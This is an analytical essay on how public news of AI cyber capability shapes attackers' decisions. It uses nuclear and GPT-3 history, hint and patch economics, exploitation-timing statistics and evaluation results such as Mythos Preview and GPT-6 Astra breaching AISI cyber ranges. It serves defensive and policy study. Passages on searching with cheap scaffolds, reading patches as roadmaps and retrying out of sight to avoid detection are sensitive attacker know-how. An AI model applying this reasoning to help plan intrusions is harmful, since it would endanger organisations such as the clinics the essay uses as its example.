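Even finding out whether an atomic bomb was possible took a lot of work. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, recounts that Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, had three committees of the National Academy of Sciences study whether a weapon was feasible. President Roosevelt gave initial approval in October 1941, more than a year before anyone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction. At roughly the same time, Germany decided against a comparable program. Even in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos were unsure that their plutonium bomb would explode, which was one reason they tested it in New Mexico that July.

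Dennis writes that anyone who has struggled to build a nuclear weapon since the first explosions at least knows "it is possible". In the decision rule, those explosions raised p to nearly 100% for any state with enough money and scientists. They also revealed V, because every government could see what the bomb did to a city and how it changed the standing of the country that owned it. So it is hard to tell how many later programs began because leaders had learned that the bomb was possible, and how many because they feared a rival who had one.

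Knowing that a solution exists also helps a team that is stuck. The first design for a plutonium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of the metal into another. In the first half of 1944, as MacKenzie relates, Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from its reactors would probably set off the reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. The laboratory abandoned the gun in July, and others had to persuade its director, Robert Oppenheimer, not to resign. It then turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, without knowing whether this would work. A foreign team that met the same obstacle in 1947 would have known that somebody had overcome it. Similarly, a gang whose first ten attempts with an AI model fail will probably give up sooner if it has never heard of anyone succeeding.

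A state can know that something is possible, have part of the instructions, and still need years to do it. The Soviet Union knew that the bomb worked and had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for it. According to Dennis, its program still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project, because it had to build an entire nuclear industry and work out for itself the practices that the Americans had developed. The knowledge may still have helped, since nobody can say how long the program would have taken without it.

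### GPT-3 and its imitators

A more recent case comes from AI, where rival developers reacted to the news. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model far larger than most models of its time. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied how others came to build similar models. Rethink Priorities' summary of his work, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, reports that DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model within seven months. Meta's attempt to copy GPT-3, the first deliberate one to succeed, took about two years.

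Cottier attributes the difference to what each developer lacked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. GPT-3 showed them this, and that existence information was nearly all these strongest rivals needed. Weaker rivals needed much more, because they could read the GPT-3 paper but lacked computing power and, to a lesser extent, expertise. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed.

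Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the published paper and the excitement that followed. Besides showing that such a model was possible, the paper gave details of its training, which Cottier thinks saved EleutherAI about a month on its largest model.

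Interest rose sharply only after outside users had tried the model and posted what it could do on Twitter. This fits the Bayesian example, in which a test by outsiders raises the estimate more than the developer's own claim. According to a researcher Cottier cites, OpenAI had tried to avoid this kind of attention by delaying the paper and writing it in undramatic language.

Those who waited also paid less. Cottier puts the total computing cost of GPT-3 at about $49 million and that of Meta's copy at about $6 million, partly because computer chips had improved and more software and know-how had become public. An attacker who learns of a capability today can likewise wait until C falls enough to make the attempt worthwhile. News of a powerful restricted model could therefore delay some attacks, because a gang that expects to download something similar next year has less reason to build its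 own now.

Meta and DeepMind are poor stand-ins for a gang in terms of funding. Cottier is 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its kind came from a company with more than $10 million, sometimes with a university or state partner. The study also covers only nine models, and Cottier describes many of its figures as highly uncertain.

### Skill that the news doesn't convey

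Sociologists of science have a general explanation for such delays: much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, skill that they acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. They conclude that if the designers stopped working and trained no successors, the bomb would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Everyone would still know that it was possible, but building one would partly mean inventing it again.

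MacKenzie's account of Los Alamos shows that by early 1943 the physicists had essentially completed the idea of the bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy. Oppenheimer had written in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had needed to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape plutonium, and set off a shell of explosive at every point at once.

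Even complete written instructions may not be enough. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. According to Dennis, their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. The designers had made the task harder by trying new materials and designs. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, and judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's program.

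Biological weapons follow a similar pattern. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on the former American and Soviet programs to argue that the right information and expertise do not guarantee a working weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book of the same title (2015) concludes that such projects rarely achieve the expected results, however much a country invests. Aum Shinrikyo had money and equipment, but the Combating Terrorism Center reports that the only anthrax it obtained was a harmless strain used for vaccines. In 1993 the cult sprayed it from the top of a Tokyo building in a liquid so thick that the drops tended to fall straight to the ground.

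To include this objection, the decision rule needs another factor. Let s be the chance that this particular attacker succeeds if the thing can be done at all. The attempt is then worth making when

```
p × s × V > C
```

The gang's calculation used an s of 100%. If s is only 10%, then even after the independent test has raised p to 81%, the combined chance is 8.1%, still below the 10% threshold. No news about what the model can do would be enough, because even a p of 100% would only bring the combined chance up to the threshold. If s is 20%, the combined chance is 1% before any report, about 4% after the developer's claim and 16% after the test, so the gang acts only after the test.

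The need for tacit knowledge therefore weakens the effect of knowing that an attack is possible, but doesn't remove it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. An attacker who is convinced that an attack is possible can also try to hire someone with the missing skill. In the same message in which he blamed the enemy's warnings, al-Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

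The objection applies less to software, where practice is much easier. A gang can try an exploit on its own test machine a hundred times in a day, whereas a state that tests a bomb uses up material that took months to produce. A beginner can therefore become competent sooner. More importantly, an AI model can supply part of the skill.

Dennis gives an example of this from biology. When scientists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and laboratories now buy the machine and train people to use it. Mythos did something similar when it wrote exploits for Anthropic engineers without security training. For someone who can use such a model, s is much higher than their own skill would suggest. But until attackers have a model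 of that quality, hearing about it doesn't improve their skills. Even with an exploit, they still have to do the rest of the crime, such as staying hidden in a network and collecting a ransom.

### Attackers who already expected it

Another reason to doubt the importance of announcements is that they may not change what the best-informed attackers do. Suppose a state's hackers already put p at 60% because they have followed the progress of AI models for years. The developer's claim raises this to 87%. Both figures are far above a threshold of 10%, so the state would have started work before the announcement and would continue after it.

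The history of GPT-3 gives this argument some support. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started building larger language models before OpenAI's paper came out. Cottier still estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, so a laboratory could foresee the general direction of progress but misjudge the timing. Attackers were in a similar position before Mythos, since earlier models had already shown growing cyber abilities.

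But people who expect a capability may still react when it arrives. Irving added that GPT-3 gave DeepMind "an organizational push". In a large organization, the specialists who believe in a project often don't control the money, and a rival's public success helps them persuade the people who do. Bush needed the National Academy's committees for much the same purpose in 1941. A military hacking unit that had long asked for more computers could have taken the published tests of Mythos to its superiors. The announcement would then affect how much the state spends and how soon, but not whether it makes the attempt.

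Learning that a capability exists should therefore matter most to attackers who are skilled enough to use it but had not expected it, or had not thought it worth the money. Experienced criminal gangs fit this description better than states or beginners, because states probably decided earlier whether to pursue the capability, and beginners have too small a chance of success until somebody sells them a tool.

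Public statements are weak evidence of what attackers have decided. China's minister of state security named Mythos as a danger in an article, but the article was a warning to defenders and is not evidence of that government's own plans for attack. Posts on criminal forums could be more informative if researchers compared those from before and after a dated event, such as the announcement of April 7. More talk about Mythos would show only that members had noticed it. Requests for programmers who can build a scaffold, or offers of money for access to a restricted model, would be better evidence of a changed decision, because the people posting them are committing resources. The most capable groups, however, have good reason to keep their plans off any forum that outsiders can read.

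## How a hint or a published fix shortens the search

News that an attack is possible raises p, the attacker's estimate of the probability that it can be done. A hint about where a flaw lies lowers C, the cost of the attempt, because without a hint the attacker spends most of the money looking in the wrong places.

Suppose the clinics' booking program has 400 files, one of which contains the flaw, and the gang pays $20 each time a model examines a file. The model finds the flaw half the time it examines the right file. One pass through the program costs $8,000 and the gang needs two passes on average, so it can expect to spend $16,000. Then somebody mentions that the program mishandles photographs. Only ten files deal with photographs, so a pass now costs $200 and the expected total is $400.

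```
                 number of places × cost per look
expected cost = ----------------------------------------------------
                 chance of noticing the flaw in the right place
```

A hint reduces the number of places an attacker has to search, and a better model is more likely to notice the flaw. A gang with a mediocre model and a good hint may therefore do as well as one with an excellent model and no hint.

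### What the OpenBSD search cost

Anthropic searched OpenBSD with a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in all, and the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. This suggests that knowing where to look would have cut the cost by a factor of 400. But Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

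The 400-fold figure is too high, partly because the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40 of them and all were equally useful, each cost about $500. The figure also depends on one run in the right place being enough. If the model finds the flaw in only one of five runs, even someone who knows the exact file will pay about $250.

| Assumptions | Cost without a hint | Cost with a hint | Saving |
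|---|---|---|---|
| Only this flaw is useful; one run is enough | $20,000 | $50 | 400-fold |
| Only this flaw is useful; five runs needed | $20,000 | $250 | 80-fold |
| 40 equally useful findings; one run is enough | $500 | $50 | 10-fold |
| 40 equally useful findings; five runs needed | $500 | $250 | 2-fold |

Which row applies depends on what the attacker wants. The old flaw was the most critical one Anthropic found in OpenBSD, and it let a stranger crash a machine remotely. An attacker who needed to do that would have had little use for the other findings. A gang that can make money from any of several dozen flaws loses much less by searching without a hint. Anthropic did not publish how often the model missed the flaw when it examined the right file, so its figures don't show how many runs an attacker with a hint would still need.

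### Whether weaker models could find the same flaws

Within days of the announcement of Mythos, security companies were arguing over whether publicly available models would have found the same flaws. The tests used in that argument also measured how much a hint helps, because the testers told the models where to look.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, described tests on flaws that Anthropic had publicized. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a stranger take over certain file servers. Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the function (a block of code that does one job) that contained the flaw. He told them that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled the length of one field. All eight found the flaw from a single question, without any tools.

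The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Fort prompted the models to consider what happens when a counter passes its maximum and starts again, which is central to the flaw. Even so, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested seven models on both versions. All seven found the flaw in every run on the old code, but six also reported a flaw in the fixed code at least once. Overall, 13 of 19 runs on the fixed code produced such a report. If a model always reports a flaw in flawed code and does so 68% of the time in sound code, then by Bayes' rule its report raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to only about 7%.

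Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave the models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to find the vulnerability in the whole file, then repeated the test with only the flawed function. Each model had eight runs per setting, making 40 runs per setting in total. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding at least partly identified the vulnerability.

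| Flaw | Whole file | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 1 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| FreeBSD | 2 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The counts for single functions use a lenient standard. The model identified all three parts of the flaw in only three of the 31 successful OpenBSD runs. The total does leave out a run in which DeepSeek R1 described the flaw and then called the code safe. Semgrep's text and tables give different results for DeepSeek on FreeBSD, and according to the text, the last figure would be 31. The whole-file counts use a strict standard, since they exclude another 18 runs in which the model mentioned the right function but put a different problem first.

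The two companies drew opposite conclusions from compatible results. Fort argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Semgrep concluded that the models could not find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". It also found that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious code. Semgrep sells such software and called this result "not unwelcome". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owners' permission), concludes that AISLE's tests should not change anyone's opinion of Mythos. That conclusion is fair because Mythos found both flaws without being told which function to examine.

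The tests show that knowing the precise location greatly helps an attacker with an ordinary model. Narrowing the search from a file to a function raised Semgrep's success rate from 3 of 80 runs to 65 of 80. At those rates, a model would need an average of about 27 runs to succeed once when given the whole file, and just over one when given the function.

Knowing the location also spares the attacker a lot of checking, which the formula for the expected cost leaves out. Suppose the booking program has 2,000 functions and a model raises a false alarm on 68% of the sound ones. The gang would have to check about 1,360 false reports to find the real one. The rate is probably lower for ordinary functions, which look less like dangerous ones than repaired functions do, but even 5% would mean 100 false reports. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, complains that models asked to find bugs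 will report some whether or not the code has any. Schneier on Security also criticizes the lack of a false-alarm rate, without which nobody can compare Mythos with the cheap models on this point.

A scaffold can filter out some false alarms by running the suspect code to see whether it crashes. When Carlini and colleagues checked reports from Opus 4.6 this way, all 112 that they sent to Firefox's developers were real. The method works for errors in how a program uses memory, but not for the clinics' missing check, because the page accepts the disguised file as if it were a photograph and doesn't crash.

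### What a scaffold can replace

In *System Over Model*, Fort next tried the search without the hint, using a simple scanner that gives cheap models every file in a program. A model summarizes each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the entire FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the fixed version.

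This is far better than the 2 of 40 that Semgrep recorded for the same flaw. Fort's scaffold and his prompts, which he had written for this general kind of error, explain some of the difference. The scoring may also explain some, since Semgrep gave credit only for a model's main finding.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 most promising using stronger coding tools and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD developer confirmed. All the experiments together cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent on the reports. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again. Cheap models and a scaffold seem to be enough to find some simple flaws, provided a skilled person sorts the results.

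The security researcher Niels Provos had a personal reason to test the OpenBSD claim, because he had added the flawed code in 1998. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes his scaffold, in which one agent directs several others and they record what they learn in a shared journal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, identified the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash while Provos steered it by hand. He already knew the flaw and its location, so these results show little about how the models would have done without a hint.

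Provos's later runs are better evidence because the improved scaffold searched without his steering. It found unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found an 18-year-old error in one of them. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Provos concludes that finding flaws is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

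That claim is too strong, even by his own results. A smaller open model couldn't run the scaffold, and Provos used Opus 4.7 and his own expertise to judge how serious the 18-year-old error was. Few attackers have 30 years of experience in finding flaws. Still, his results show that in the spring of 2026 a skilled person could search for unknown flaws without access to a restricted model.

The choice of model also depends on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports on flaws that let one user open another's records, for example by changing a number in a web address. Mythos came 15th out of 17 by the share of these flaws it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. The comparison was uneven, because Mythos was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time and Semgrep scored its answers differently. Such flaws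 matter to a dental clinic, and an attacker looking for them may still not need the best model.

Most hints that reach attackers are less precise than a function name. After Anthropic's hint about the virtual machine monitor, for example, an attacker still had to identify the product and search every part of it that fit the description. How much such a hint helps depends on how much code is left to search and whether the attacker has a scaffold that can search it.

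### The patch as a hint

The most precise hint is usually the software maker's own patch, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug". When the booking company releases its patch, anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see that one function now checks whether a file is a photograph. That change reveals the flaw and suggests how to attack it.

Developers of open-source software publish the changed lines, often with a note explaining them. With other software, an attacker has only the finished programs from before and after the fix, whose computer instructions are hard for people to read. That difficulty offers less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and then search that code for flaws.

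Anthropic also tested how well the model could use published information by giving it a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the more difficult exploits, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic estimates that such work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

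These results don't mean that half of all patches lead to a break-in, because the attacker must already have an account on the machine. The two exploits that Anthropic explained in detail also need a setting that is turned off on most well-protected machines. The flaws dated from 2024 and 2025, so the model's training data might have included information about them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

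Knowing where a flaw lies also doesn't guarantee an exploit. Mythos found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. An attacker with a patch doesn't have to search for the flaw but still has to build the exploit, so the patch's value depends on how well the attacker's model can build one.

The faster attackers do that work, the more victims are left. Suppose that 3,000 of the 5,000 clinics install the patch over 30 days, 100 each day, and the other 2,000 never install it. A gang that needs two weeks to turn the patch into an exploit can attack 3,600 clinics. If it needs only one day, it can attack 4,900.

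A fix can also draw attention to flaws it doesn't repair. Two of the bugs Fort reported were in the same part of FreeBSD as the flaw Anthropic had publicized, and one of them existed because FreeBSD lacked a fix from 2017. Fort's scanner examined the whole kernel, so Fort didn't need the publicity to find them. But an attacker with less time could reasonably start with the code around a recent patch, since a programmer who forgot a check once may have forgotten it elsewhere.

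### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Statistics on the time from disclosure to attack appear to differ widely, but they can both be right because they measure different things. In *M-Trends 2026*, Google's security firm Mandiant estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on software flaws, reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026.

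VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts from the date a flaw's entry appears in CVE, a public catalog of numbered flaws, as an approximation of when defenders learn of the flaw. The US agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures how long a flaw takes to reach that list, and found that the median time fell in 2025.

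| Measure | Counting starts | Counting stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's average | When the patch comes out | When attackers first exploit the flaw |
| VulnCheck's median | When the CVE entry appears | At the earliest evidence of exploitation |
| Rapid7's median | When the flaw becomes public | When CISA adds the flaw to its list |

CISA may add a flaw to its catalog well after the first attack, so Rapid7's measure partly reflects how quickly the agency works. The lists also differ in size. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for its own catalog and 82 for CISA's.

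Mandiant's average is negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 25 days before the patch and three flaws 35 days after it. The average is

```
(7 × −25 + 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days
```

In this example, everyone had 35 days to install the patches for the three N-days. The average would fall further if attackers used more zero-days, even if they took just as long to exploit a published fix. In Mandiant's data, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 were zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on a Google forum.

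Google's average still fell sharply over the long term, from 63 days for 2018 to minus one for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because the average had already turned negative more than a year before Mythos, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The number of exploited zero-days has not risen steadily either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

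VulnCheck's data are more useful for judging patches as hints, because they separate attacks before publication from those after it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The breakdown below comes from the same report.

| First known exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
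| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The second row would include most of the flaws that attackers exploited by working quickly from a patch or a public description. It has almost as many flaws for six months of 2026 as for all of 2025, so the pace nearly doubled. This fits the idea that attackers are getting faster at using published information, but the data don't show whether they used AI. Garrity also counted all flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, including those exploited beforehand. That count changed little, with about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

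As the last row shows, nearly a third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in 2026 had been public for over a year, so old patches are still worth installing. Some of these flaws may have been exploited earlier without anyone noticing, which would make attackers look slower than they are.

### Whether more patches create more openings

Developers are fixing more flaws than ever, partly because AI finds so many, and each patch may give attackers a hint about the flaw it fixes. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, including the 271 found with Mythos. Garrity reports that the first half of the year had 45% more new CVE entries than the previous six months.

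A patch doesn't create the flaw, however. It removes the danger for those who install it and makes the flaw easier to find for anyone attacking those who don't. Let a be the chance that attackers find the clinics' flaw by themselves within a year if the company never fixes it, and b the chance that they build an exploit from the patch. Without a patch, all 5,000 clinics are exposed. With one, 2,000 are. In that year the patch reduces the expected number of clinics open to attack if

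```
b × 2,000 < a × 5,000     or, put differently,     a > 0.4 × b
```

If a is 2% and b is 20%, the expected number rises from 100 clinics to 400, so for that year the patch does more harm than good. If AI makes searching easy enough to raise a to 10%, the number without a patch is 500, and the patch is safer. Better models also raise b, so the result depends on whether they help attackers more in finding flaws or in exploiting published ones. Over several years the case for patching gets stronger, because an unfixed flaw stays in every clinic, while the number of unpatched clinics usually falls.

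So far, attacks have not increased as fast as disclosures. Garrity found only 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months. There were 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE entries, compared with 2.7 at the peak in late 2023. He also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Of 126 published flaws from Anthropic's program, attackers had exploited one.

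One explanation is that attackers already had more known flaws than they could use. Flashpoint reports that 19% of the 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 had public or working exploit code. That is about 4,100 flaws, roughly 17 times the number it recorded as under attack. A gang with a hundred usable exploits won't gain much from ten more, because it is limited by how many members can break into networks and collect ransoms. This would change if AI agents took over more of that work.

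It is also too early to be sure. The median delay is 80 days, so many attacks on flaws published in May or June would not have appeared in data that end in June. Garrity expects the effect of the recent increase to take time to show.

More patches can also overwhelm the people who install them. A technician who visits a clinic once a month may have time for ten updates but not for 30, and each update left for the next visit gives attackers another month to exploit the flaw it fixes. The order of installation then matters more than the number of updates. A third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and attackers also often targeted the devices that connect an organization's network to the internet. Strangers can reach the clinic's booking page just as easily, so the technician should patch it before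 the program that prints appointment cards.

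## Why the upper limit of a model's ability matters to attackers

An attacker who has a patch or a hint still needs a model that can turn it into an exploit. A model's average performance is how often it succeeds in ordinary use, while its capability ceiling is the most it can achieve with the best tools, instructions and budget. A clinic that uses a model to answer patients' emails cares about the average because every wrong answer goes to a patient. Attackers can discard failed attempts, so they care more about whether the model can ever produce a working exploit.

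*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, shows how far a model's upper limit can exceed its average performance. The model's average success rate on ten long attack scenarios was 59%, but it completed nine of the ten at least once.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

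```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas in the earlier decision rule it was the chance that an attack is possible at all. The formula's result corresponds to s in that rule, the attacker's overall chance of success.

In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) that represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed every step in three of its ten attempts, so its success rate per attempt, p, is about 30%. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5).

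A failed attack can alert the victim, however. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign because somebody notices it. The attacker gets another attempt only by failing and escaping notice, which happens 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. The chance of success within five attempts is then

```
0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 46%
```

The table gives the chance of at least one success for different numbers of attempts.

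| Attempts | Failures never end the campaign | Each failure has a 10% chance of ending it | Each failure has a 50% chance of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 61% | 44% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 46% |

In the last column, attempts after the third add almost nothing, so an attacker wants to fail where nobody is watching. The gang can install the booking program on its own computer, let a model fail there for a week, and contact a clinic only once it has a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, which makes reliable ones valuable. For one flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended on luck.

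The gang can also spread its attempts over many clinics, since a failure at one rarely warns the next. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, attacking 2,000 clinics produces 20 victims on average. Against a single target, 300 unnoticed attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A model too unreliable for legitimate use may therefore still be useful to attackers.

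These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a model fails because the network has no flaw it can exploit, every attempt will fail. All ten of AISI's attempts were on the same range, so success depended on what the model happened to try, and trying again made sense. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. Three successes in ten are compatible with success rates from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so the chance of succeeding within five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to 99%.

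Some published scores already include repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports whether a model solves each of its simulated networks at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI's scores on short puzzles are averages over single attempts. A model that solves a network in 5% of single attempts would have a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16. An attacker who overlooks this difference when comparing scores could pick the wrong model.

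### How far ceilings rose in 2026

Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Both models' exploits worked against the part of Firefox that runs web programs, tested separately from the rest of the browser. At the upper limit of its ability, a model already on public sale could therefore produce such exploits for anyone willing to pay for several hundred attempts, even though the average success rates suggest that the ability arrived with Mythos.

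In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results from three harder tests:

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take control of V8 using one of 41 known flaws | 21 flaws | No other model managed one with the same scaffold |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal from 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million in simulated money | Next-best model tested: about $20 million |

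The ExploitBench result is close to an upper limit because it counts a flaw if any of several attempts succeeded. One other model on the public scoreboard succeeded on two of the 41 flaws, using a scaffold its owner hasn't published. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws. The test's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can give an attacker control, so the model exploited roughly a quarter of those that were possible. The designers had also switched off some standard protections. SCONE-bench is unusual in measuring the attacker's gain, the V in the decision rule, as well as success. Its totals come from the best of eight attempts.

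Epoch AI estimated from the tests it gathered that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. An attacker or defender who had extended the trend line would have expected a model this capable around November.

OpenAI's models then went further. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the Italian company noze, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Irregular tested the same model on current software and devices with no planted flaws. The model completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone during these tests. The browser exploit worked only because Irregular had turned off a protection that normally contains such attacks.

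Models have improved in the same way on AISI's ranges, which test a whole attack. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that the April version had failed to solve. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
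|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, stresses that the range had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate parts for the offices, the system managers and the researchers. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer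 for administrators and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The models started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no passwords for the company's network. AISI told them only that their goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research part.

They reached it by forming hypotheses about the protected services, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

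The totals for GPT-6 Astra cover only runs that finished, so a run that broke off doesn't count as a failure. Even so, a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of winning twelve runs in a row. At success rates that high, the model's average performance is close to its best and an attacker seldom needs a second attempt, so a defender who notices only failed attacks will notice very few.

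### What a known ceiling tells an attacker

Attackers can first use such results to find out which steps still need a person. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded at evasion (avoiding detection) 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that needs all three skills would therefore succeed at most about 52% of the time. A gang could raise that limit to about 90% by hiring a specialist who evades detection 90% of the time, but hiring another programmer would not raise it.

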